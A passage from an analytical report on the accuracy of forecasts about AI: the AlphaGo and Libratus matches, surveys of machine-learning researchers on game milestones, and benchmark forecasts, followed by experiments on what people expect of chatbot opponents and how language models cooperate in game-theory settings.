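A deficit of 456 points implies that the October version would have won about 7% of games against Lee, which is in the middle of the professionals' range. The March version was 139 points ahead of Lee, which implies about a 69% chance of winning each game and an 82% chance of winning the match. These ratings came out after the match, with the benefit of hindsight, but they show that the professionals had judged the October program well and underestimated how much it would improve.

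Chris Maddison, one of the DeepMind researchers who worked on AlphaGo, told the University of Toronto that the team also did not know how the program's current strength compared with that of a player like Lee. They had the Fan Hui games "as an anchor" for its strength in October, and internal tests gave them some confidence. Outsiders had only the Fan Hui games and had to guess how strong the program had become since then.

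The forecasters' guesses varied with the history they consulted. The superforecaster who forecast 5% looked to chess, where computers took nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating Garry Kasparov, and considered five months "really ambitious" for a similar leap. In the days before the match, a member commenting on Uberdude's poll assumed that AlphaGo would improve at a steady rate and catch up with Lee in two years, which meant a gain of about 100 rating points by March. The later ratings imply that it gained about 595.

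AlphaGo's own history suggested much faster progress. Forum members had heard second-hand that it played at about the level of a strong amateur in February 2015, eight months before it beat Fan Hui. On that basis, a member called pookpooi expected AlphaGo to win 5–0 if it kept improving at the same rate and 3–2 if progress levelled off. Another member argued under Uberdude's poll that Go programs had tended to improve in large jumps separated by long plateaus, but nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether AlphaGo had reached a plateau.

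DeepMind's choice of opponent and date was one other source of evidence. On Good Judgment Open, the person questioning the 5% forecast asked why a team with so little chance would offer a $1 million prize and schedule the match for March, when waiting until April or May would have given it more time. The superforecaster didn't want to read too much into DeepMind's actions. Uberdude gave a better reply, that a million dollars is a trivial sum for Google and the publicity was already worth more. That weakens the argument from the prize but not the one from the date. Cauwet and Teytaud noted that only DeepMind could test the new version beforehand, so its optimism might prove reliable.

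This argument is the clearest case of evidence that didn't come from the Fan Hui games, and it favoured the correct outcome. Most members of the open crowds left no reasons, so it is unclear whether they did better because they took the argument seriously.

### After two games

AlphaGo won the first two games, on 9 and 10 March. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) confirms that Lee lost the first three games before winning the fourth. Good Judgment Open closed its question at 01:00 UTC on 12 March, three hours before the third game was due to start, so the final 98% was a forecast that AlphaGo, already leading 2–0, would win at least one of the remaining three games. It is very weak evidence of how well the crowd had judged the match in advance.

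In Metaculus' question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, 73 forecasters gave him a 25% chance, with a range of 10% to 59%. Lee won the fourth game on 13 March, after he played a brilliant 78th move and AlphaGo replied with a mistake.

The 98% forecast that AlphaGo would win the match and the 25% forecast that Lee would win at least one of the three remaining games are consistent if people were unsure how strong AlphaGo was. Suppose there was an 85% chance that AlphaGo was good enough to win 95% of games against Lee, and a 15% chance that the two were evenly matched. AlphaGo would then win the match about 98% of the time, and Lee would win at least one of the three games about 25% of the time. If AlphaGo instead had a fixed chance of winning each game and the games were independent, the 98% would imply about a 73% chance per game, and Lee would have had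 a 61% chance of at least one win.

Lee's win doesn't show that 25% was a bad forecast, because events with a 25% chance happen one time in four. Someone who started with even odds on whether his real chance was 25% or 50% should move only to 2 to 1 in favour of 50% after his win, since a win is twice as likely at 50%. If a crowd gave 25% to twenty unrelated events and ten of them happened, the same comparison would give odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of 50%.

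The later ratings suggest that 25% was too low. If AlphaGo had a 69% chance of winning each game, Lee had about a 67% chance of winning at least one of three. If so, the crowd may have given too much weight to AlphaGo's latest public games, as others had before the match, though this time those games made the program look stronger than it was.

### The 2017 Go questions

By January 2017, forecasters had much more evidence of AlphaGo's strength. A new version, called Master, had just won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Four days later, Metaculus asked whether any human would beat AlphaGo that year, and the forecast ended at 1%. In *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, a poll by pookpooi (2017), 46 of 53 members of the same Go forum expected AlphaGo to beat both Ke Jie, then the world number one, and a team of Chinese professionals.

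Google DeepMind (2017) records that AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie. For the team game, 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *OK, fine, can FIVE human Go masters defeat AlphaGo?* (2017) gave the humans a 15% chance of winning, and the humans lost.

When one forum member joked that their predictions had improved along with AlphaGo, another answered that there had been very little information in 2016. That seems right, but the 2017 questions were also easier because underrating the program was less likely to change the predicted winner. Programs usually get stronger between public appearances, so forecasters who rely on the last appearance tend to underrate them. In 2016 this error led many people to pick the wrong winner. By 2017 Master was already more than 1,200 points above Lee's rating, so forecasters could have underrated it by several hundred points and still made it the clear favourite.

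### Libratus

On 11 January 2017, Carnegie Mellon University's program Libratus began a 20-day poker contest at a Pittsburgh casino against four leading professionals, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. They played heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em, a two-player form of poker with no restriction on bet sizes. *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017) reported betting odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against the program, which imply a 17 to 20% chance of winning.

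The last public evidence was the 2015 defeat of Claudico, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program. *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning* (Darrow, 2017) described it as a narrow loss over 80,000 hands. One commenter on the AlphaGo question at Good Judgment Open had watched that contest and remembered that the margin wasn't statistically significant and that only two of the four professionals seemed to be trying. The result was therefore weak evidence even of Claudico's own ability.

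It was weaker still about Libratus, which Spice called a "two-generation leap" from its predecessor. Libratus's developers had used about 15 million core-hours of supercomputer time to work out its strategy. Les, who had also played in 2015, said he didn't know what to expect and compared Libratus to someone who had spent years practising in Antarctica and was only now starting to play other people.

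Claudico is the most likely reason for the long odds, but nobody seems to have recorded why people bet as they did. Poker fans may also have backed players they admired, and bookmakers set odds partly to balance the money bet on each side.

Libratus was ahead after the first day and finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead after 120,000 hands, or nearly $15 a hand, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the organisers paired the professionals and gave one member of each pair the cards that Libratus held against the other, so any run of good cards for the program also went to a human. The developers reported that the result was statistically significant.

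Each night of the contest, the supercomputer also fixed the three most important weaknesses that the professionals had found in the program that day. Bettors may not have expected these fixes.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier scores depend heavily on the date of the forecast:

| Event | Time of forecast | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program beats a Go professional in 2016 | Before the Fan Hui news | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
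| Same event | 1 March 2016 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Day before the match | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Same event | AlphaGo leading 2–0 | 98% | Yes | 0.0004 |
| Lee wins one of the last three games | AlphaGo leading 2–0 | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| A human beats AlphaGo in 2017 | Final forecast | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Five masters together beat AlphaGo | Final forecast | 15% | No | 0.02 |
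| Libratus beats four professionals | Start of the contest | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |

The average Brier score over the six events is 0.21 with the later forecast for each of the first two events, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. With the earlier forecasts, the average is 0.31, which is worse. The superforecasters who gave AlphaGo a 5% and an 8% chance of beating Lee score 0.90 and 0.85 on that match.

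Six events are far too few to draw a calibration curve, and these six aren't independent. The forecasts for the match against Lee and for Lee's chances in the last three games both depended on how much AlphaGo had improved since October. Both 2017 Go questions depended on whether Master was as strong as its 60 wins suggested. The 120,000 hands of poker make it very likely that Libratus was the better player, but the match provides only one outcome to compare with the bookmakers' forecast.

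The forecasts show some sign of a consistent bias against the programs. Forecasters underrated AlphaGo before the Fan Hui news, professionals underrated it before the Lee match, and bettors underrated Libratus. But if errors were equally likely in either direction, all three would fall in the same direction a quarter of the time. People also remember these contests largely because the programs won. Claudico lost in 2015, and if a crowd expected it to win, that would be evidence against this bias, but no pooled forecast for that contest seems to have survived.

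## 2017 to 2025: dates for game milestones and the wider record on AI

The forecasts for AlphaGo and Libratus mostly concerned contests weeks or months away, but forecasting when AI will first master a game means looking years ahead. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The survey asked when 32 tasks, eight of them involving games, would become feasible for AI. Each researcher saw only a few tasks, so between 24 and 44 people answered each game question.

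Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. To pool the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points, showing how the chance rose over time. They then averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%.

| Milestone | Pooled date | Status in early 2023 |
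|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time, given video of the screen | 2022 | Not met as worded |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2023 | Not met |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Disputed, perhaps met in 2020 |
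| Explain a program's moves in a game to a layman | 2026 | Met by 2022 |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice within 10 minutes | 2028 | Not met |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many practice games as they have had | 2034 | Not met |

The last column is based on Levermore (2023) and Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which both graded the whole list. Only the poker forecast was close. The researchers expected Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, to be the first game AI mastered, and the median answer gave AI a 90% chance of mastering it by 2022.

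### Milestones that are hard to grade

In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, and Alexander's three judges all accepted this as enough to meet the milestone. But Pluribus did not enter the World Series, and the survey didn't specify how often a program would have to win a tournament that depends heavily on luck.

In StarCraft, a fast strategy game in which players can't see everything their opponent is doing, the dispute is about what information the program may use. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that programs took about 21 years from the game's 1998 release to go from beginner to high professional level, which they therefore reached in about 2019, three years before the pooled date. But the milestone allowed the program only a video of the screen, while DeepMind's AlphaStar, the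 best known of these programs, received data about the units directly from the game's software. So although the forecast was too pessimistic about playing strength, it was too optimistic about the milestone as written.

The dispute over Atari is about the standard of comparison. In March 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in a common test set. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought this probably met the milestone. The median respondent had given that only a 10% chance of happening by 2021. Most of the baseline scores came from testers who had practised each game for about two hours, and Grace easily found higher human scores online. The test set also leaves out hundreds of Atari games, but Grace didn't think this mattered much, because researchers had picked 50 of the 57 more or less at random.

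Levermore and Alexander both marked the same milestone as unmet. Alexander's list describes it as beating "the best human Atari players". That is a harder test than beating professional testers, which may explain his verdict.

Some milestones limit how much a program can practise, but a lab that wants the strongest possible program has no reason to accept such a limit. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee Sedol's life. The survey also counted a task as feasible if a top lab could do it within a year "if they chose to", so a milestone may remain unmet because nobody with enough resources has tried to reach it. Angry Birds could be an example. TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* reports that humans were still undefeated in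 2017. The game had an annual competition for AI programs, but it never attracted the kind of effort that DeepMind put into Go.

These judgements have a large effect on the experts' score. For each of the 32 milestones, Levermore took the median chance respondents gave of it being met within 5.5 years of the survey, and rounded it down to 10%, 50% or 90% (or up to 10% if it was lower). This gives a Brier score of 0.21 for all 32 milestones and 0.20 for the eight game milestones. If Agent57 is counted as meeting the Atari milestone, the score for games rises to 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

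Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well. He estimated that they had expected AI to meet about 9 milestones, and he counted 10 that it had met. But AI met 31% of the milestones, and someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. The experts were about right on the overall pace but, at least after Levermore's rounding, showed little skill at predicting which milestones would come first. He judged that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

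### The same questions asked again

The dates also depended on how the researchers phrased the question. For the Go milestone, the respondents who named a year for each probability had a median of 8.5 years, about half the pooled figure of 17.6. Part of the gap comes from the method of averaging, but AI Impacts found that people generally gave later dates when asked for the probability by a given year. A larger sample would not remove this error, because respondents share it. Averaging the answers to the two versions, as Grace and colleagues did, helps only if the truth lies between them.

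The 2022 repeat of the survey suggests another shared error. By Alexander's figures, the forecast dates for the eight game milestones had moved later by a median of 5.5 years in the six years since the first survey, and those for all 32 milestones by a median of three. The new respondents expected the poker milestone to be met in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. They also expected five milestones to take four to ten years, but Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT met them three months after the survey.

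Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for a hard but solvable problem. If so, they would give much the same number whenever someone asked. Their forecasts would look accurate if the milestone happened to arrive after about that many years, as several did after the 2016 survey, but badly wrong if someone repeated the survey just before the milestone arrived.

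*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next survey, which put the same 32 questions to a larger group in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This time the pooled dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. The date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. If the researchers revised their views in response to the same few products, they probably shared much of their earlier error too.

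### Superhuman Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray them. In July 2022, Metaculus opened a question on when AI would "first be revealed to be superhuman" at it. Four months later, Meta (2022) announced CICERO, which it described as the first AI to play the game at a human level. Marginal Revolution's *AI Conquers Diplomacy* (2022) reports that across 40 games with 82 people, CICERO scored more than twice the other players' average and ranked in the top 10%.

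That is strong play, but it falls short of beating the best humans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz studied a sample game and judged CICERO's tactics mediocre. One of CICERO's developers replied that expert players considered its tactics extremely strong and saw more room for improvement in its dialogue.

The methods that worked for Go are also least reliable for dialogue. In a two-player game with one winner and one loser, a program that plays against itself for long enough can in principle become unbeatable. But a Diplomacy program needs human allies, and playing against copies of itself can teach it habits of cooperation that people don't share.

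In late 2025, 98 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022) had a median date of 4 December 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2025 to September 2028. The current median, from 101 forecasters, is 11 July 2027. The question is still open, so the forecast cannot be scored yet. As with Angry Birds, the answer depends partly on whether anyone with the resources wants to build such a program and test it in public.

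### Too much progress or too little?

Eight game milestones and one open question are too few to show whether crowd forecasts about AI tend to err in one direction. Forecasts about AI in general provide more evidence, but that evidence is inconsistent.

The earliest review found slight signs that forecasters expected too much progress. It covered 259 Metaculus questions about AI, of which 64 had resolved by July 2021. The reviewer used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. On 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a certain date, the forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. There would be about a 2.5% chance of so few if the questions were independent, but they weren't, since a general slowdown in AI would affect many of them at once. On 16 questions that asked for a number, progress was faster than forecast on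 eight and slower on eight.

In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus, and it later analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no bias overall.

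The number of forecasters on a question ranged from about 25 to 100 and had no visible relation to accuracy. The error formula predicts this for crowds of this size if the forecasters' errors are correlated.

Forecasters also underestimated benchmark scores in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI results: scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

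These four results are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who underrated language models in 2022 would probably have been wrong on all of them. Across all 38 tournament questions that had resolved, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

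Forecasts for 2025 came much closer. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of that year:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
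| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI's reviewer read the few dozen explanations respondents left and suggested two causes. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were without extending the existing trend. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well at hacking contests attracts scrutiny. This second argument is about what companies will publish, so it could have misled even a forecaster who judged the models' ability correctly.

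### Why the direction of the error changes

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. In the 2021 review, six of the seven date questions that had resolved did so earlier than forecast. A question about a distant event could have resolved by then only if the event came early, and the late ones were still open, so this result is not clear evidence that people underestimated the pace of progress.

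Forecast errors also depend on the subject. Benchmark scores rise when companies compete to raise them, while a game milestone can go unmet for years if nobody works on it. That would explain why experts were too optimistic about Angry Birds and forecasters too pessimistic about Cybench. But the pattern is not reliable. Many forecasters knew that companies were working hard to improve their scores on SWE-Bench Verified, and still expected slightly higher scores than the companies achieved. Forecasters do not underestimate every technology either. Those in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

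Forecasts on a single question can go from too low to too high depending on when they are made. While the 2025 survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The 2021 review used early forecasts and Open Philanthropy used final ones, so their findings are not directly comparable. The 2021 review and many of the questions in Open Philanthropy's analysis also ended before ChatGPT's release, while the 2022 tournament's AI questions resolved after it.

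The choice of forecasters also matters, but not consistently. The 2025 respondents came mostly through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast was slightly or substantially too low on four of the five benchmarks, although people with such views might be expected to overshoot. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

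Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts in 2022, but no longer were by spring 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Both groups still seem to have underestimated short-term progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage tasks of about three and a half hours at that success rate, up from one and a half. Before the survey closed, in May, the evaluator METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Raising the superforecasters' prediction to correct for their greater caution in 2022 would have moved it in the right direction, but the correction would have been based on a gap with the experts that no longer existed.

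## 2024 to 2026: what people expect of chatbot opponents and how the chatbots play

The forecasts of Go matches and benchmark scores were about how well AI would perform. Someone who plays against a chatbot has to forecast how it will behave, and since 2024 researchers have studied these forecasts in several experiments where people play games with chatbots.

### A number game against ChatGPT and Claude

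In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) recruited 72 students in April 2024 for a game in which three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100. The player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3, and players who tie share the prize.

Someone who expects the others to pick at random, and so to average 50, might pick about 33. Someone who expects the others to pick 33 should go lower, to about 22, and so on. This reasoning stops only at zero, which is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by switching. Few people go that far. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gives about 37 as the typical first guess.

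Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average pick was 29 against students and 23 against the chatbots. Half of the students picked a lower number against the chatbots, by 18 on average, while over a third picked a higher one, by about 7. Three students picked zero against other students, and 11 picked zero against the chatbots.

Barak and Costa-Gomes then asked the students to explain their picks. Of the 11 who had picked zero, six mentioned the models' ability to reason their way to it. Four others expected the models to cooperate by picking the same number as everyone else, so that all three players would share the prize. This expectation is odd because sharing the prize doesn't make it bigger.

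Part of the gap may come from practice, since the students played all their games against people first. When the researchers left out the one session that began with the three-player game against people, the gap shrank from 6 to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence for an increase in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7% of picks, was slightly stronger (p = 0.07). Students who had shown a good grasp of the game also seemed more likely to pick zero against the chatbots, but this result is uncertain because the paper gives the size of that group as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

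The chatbots themselves showed no sign of deep reasoning. Two months earlier, the researchers had asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 the question, and both picked 50. ChatGPT's explanation referred to the "centipede game", which is a different game.

### What a pick reveals about a belief

If both opponents pick 50 and you pick *x*, the target is two thirds of (100 + *x*)/3, or (200 + 2*x*)/9. Picking 200/7, about 28.6, hits the target exactly, but any whole number from 0 to 49 wins because it is closer to the target than 50 is. The six students who wrongly expected the models to reason their way to zero therefore still won.

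The same is true of any number above zero that both opponents pick, because any lower number will win. Zero loses only if the higher of the opponents' numbers is more than a quarter above the lower, as with 20 and 40. So a student who expected two chatbots to give similar answers had a good reason to pick zero, even without a view on how clever the chatbots were.

Suppose instead that the students aimed exactly at the target. A player who expects both opponents to pick *m* should then pick 4*m*/7, so the averages of 23 and 29 would mean that the students expected about 40 from the chatbots and 51 from each other. The chatbots picked 50 and the students averaged 29, so the students would have predicted ChatGPT and Claude much better than they predicted their fellow students. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the picks don't reliably show what the students expected.

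Asking people directly avoids this problem. Barak and Costa-Gomes did so for human opponents in a two-player version of the game. Each student distributed 17 tokens, one for every other student in the session, over 20 ranges of numbers, producing a forecast that can be scored. For the chatbots, students answered only the open question about their reasons, after picking their numbers and with no payment for accuracy. The experiment is decent evidence that people treat chatbots differently from other people, but it contains no forecast of the chatbots' play that could be tested for calibration.

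### The assumption that chatbots are rational

Newer models seem to pick lower numbers. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, collected 15 comparisons of language models with people. In one, by Alekseenko and colleagues, the models played this game with more sophistication than the people in the original experiments. Affonso tested 25 models on the game, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and also found that they reasoned several steps ahead.

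If both chatbots picked zero, a player would have to pick zero too, and would get a third of the prize. The students' average pick of 23 would lose. The assumption of rationality was therefore wrong for the chatbots the students faced, but it is probably more accurate for current ones.

We can't safely assume the same holds in other games. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), models played a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. The models reasoned fewer steps ahead than people do, although earlier studies had found models at least equal to people in the two-thirds game. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games where both players need to settle on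 the same option.

Teo suggests that models do well in famous games because the solutions appear in their training data, so they can recall an answer instead of working it out. If so, forecasters should expect models to play the textbook solution mainly in famous games. The prisoner's dilemma fits this explanation poorly, because many models don't defect, even though that textbook answer is at least as famous as the solutions to the other games.

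### The assumption that chatbots are nice

The four students were not the only people who expected cooperation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, some with GPT-5.2 and some with another person. When the players could exchange messages, they cooperated with the model at least as much as with a human partner. They also tended to reciprocate a human partner's moves, but to cooperate with the model whatever it did.

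That makes sense for someone who trusts the model not to cheat, and in this experiment the trust was mostly justified, since GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. But GPT-5.2's cooperation collapsed when Ye and colleagues changed only the layout of its instructions, so people who learned to trust it here would have been badly wrong about how it played there.

Other people seem to expect worse of chatbots, or to care less about how a game with one turns out. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants made decisions that lowered payoffs in all five games when ChatGPT decided on their partner's behalf. Here too, the choices alone don't show whether participants expected ChatGPT to choose badly or disliked dealing with it.

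*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) comes closer to a forecast, because the researchers asked people what they expected a partner to choose in a prisoner's dilemma. Partners were labelled "AI" or "human", but all were simple scripted programs. Expectations were similar under both labels. In nearly half of the cases people expected cooperation and cooperated themselves, and in another 10 to 20% they expected cooperation but defected, so about 60% expected their partner to cooperate.

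### One forecast for six models

A forecast of 60% may seem a safe compromise when nobody knows much about the opponent, but it does badly if "AI" has no single tendency. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested six models in groups of five copies of the same model. In each of 20 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token that an agent contributed returned only 0.32 to that agent. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each agent does best by contributing nothing. These are the results when the agents couldn't send messages and nobody could punish them:

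| Model | Decisions with any contribution | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.44 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.52 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0 |

Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude's 100% cooperation rate means that it always gave something. On average, it gave half of its tokens.

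Suppose that everyone in a crowd gives "an AI" a 60% chance of cooperating in any round, and that we apply this forecast to three of the models:

| Model | Actual rate | Expected Brier score of the 60% forecast | Expected score for someone who knows the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0.160 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 0.232 | 0.230 |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0.360 | 0 |
| Average | 55% | 0.251 | 0.077 |

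The crowd's average score is no better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Its forecast is within ten percentage points of the true cooperation rate for only one of the six models. The forecast would still look well calibrated to someone who checked it only against the six models' combined cooperation rate, which was 63%.

The crowd's forecast is too low for Claude and too high for Qwen, so neither a single correction nor more people with the same view can fix both errors. Extremising the forecast by doubling its log-odds, which turns 60% into 69%, slightly worsens the average score, from 0.251 to 0.269. Asking forecasters about each model separately would help.

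Even then, past results can mislead. When Seyedin and colleagues reran the condition without messages as part of another experiment, Gemini cooperated 55.5% of the time instead of 96%, and Grok 4.5% instead of 16%. Each setup had only five runs. Those runs contain 500 decisions, but the decisions are far from independent because the five copies react to the same pool round after round.

The rules of the game also strongly affect how much the agents cooperate. Letting them send public messages raised the average cooperation rate from 59% to 92%. Grok cooperated fully once a manager could punish the players. Qwen never cooperated on its own but cooperated fully in mixed groups with an elected manager, so a forecaster who knew only the first result would have been wrong about the mixed groups.

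Seyedin and colleagues also varied whether the agents were told that the other players were AI models, people, a mixture of the two, or unknown. Five of the six models cooperated 96% to 100% of the time whatever they were told. The researchers conclude that beliefs about the other players don't matter, but these agents could talk to each other and had an elected manager, so their cooperation was already close to its maximum.

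Qwen had more room to change. It cooperated 88.5% of the time with unknown players and 96.5% with players it was told were human. In an earlier experiment with the same setup but no statement about the other players, it cooperated at most 76% of the time. The difference between the two experiments was therefore larger than the effect of any belief about the other players. But Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 played differently when it received information about its opponent, so it remains unclear whether such beliefs affect how chatbots play.

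### When the game is about to end

Models also differ in how they respond when a game is likely to end soon. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs in the table near the start of this report. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round and told the models that chance.

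If a match ends with probability *p* after each round, it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. Against an opponent who cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the match, always cooperating earns 3 points a round, for an average total of 3/*p*. Always defecting earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 4 + 1/*p*. The last two columns show how often two of the models cooperated against all opponents.

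| Chance of ending after each round | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

At 75%, a forecaster who assumed that AI is rational would have been almost exactly right about Gemini but almost completely wrong about GPT-4o mini. The reverse would have been true for a forecaster who assumed that AI is nice. At 10%, the two assumptions lead to much the same forecast, so a crowd could forecast well without knowing which was correct.

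The models' written explanations fit this pattern. According to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, 98.6% of Gemini's explanations in the 75% tournament mentioned the short horizon. Explanations from OpenAI's model mentioned it less often, and those mentions rarely changed the model's move.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini as having done the exact opposite of Gemini, but its higher rate may have a simpler explanation. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, a match lasts 1.3 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the opponent has done anything to punish. GPT-4o mini may have opened as generously as usual and had fewer occasions to retaliate. The researchers also ran each tournament only once, and GPT-4o mini dropped out of this one after two of the five phases.

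In Affonso's experiments, the agents knew which round would be the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. Forecasters who knew only that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time overall would have had no warning that it would stop cooperating in the final round.

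### Reputations that go out of date

The 2025 tournaments gave each company's models a clear reputation. A typical headline, from 404 Media, was *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*. But The Decoder warned that the models were small, that some were old, and that newer ones might behave differently.

They did. Affonso played 16 mostly small models against each other and against fixed strategies in 38 games, ten of which tested cooperation. The cooperation rates of three successive generations were:

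| Company | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

The two companies had swapped places, so a crowd relying on the 2025 news coverage would have ranked their newest models in the wrong order.

Affonso's most striking comparison, between cooperation rates of 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano and 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, needs more caution. Opus was one of nine frontier models that played only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, with one trial for each combination. GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. Most models cooperate more with partners who cooperate, so some of the gap may be due to the difference in opponents. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the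 decline among OpenAI's small models doesn't hold for all of the company's models.

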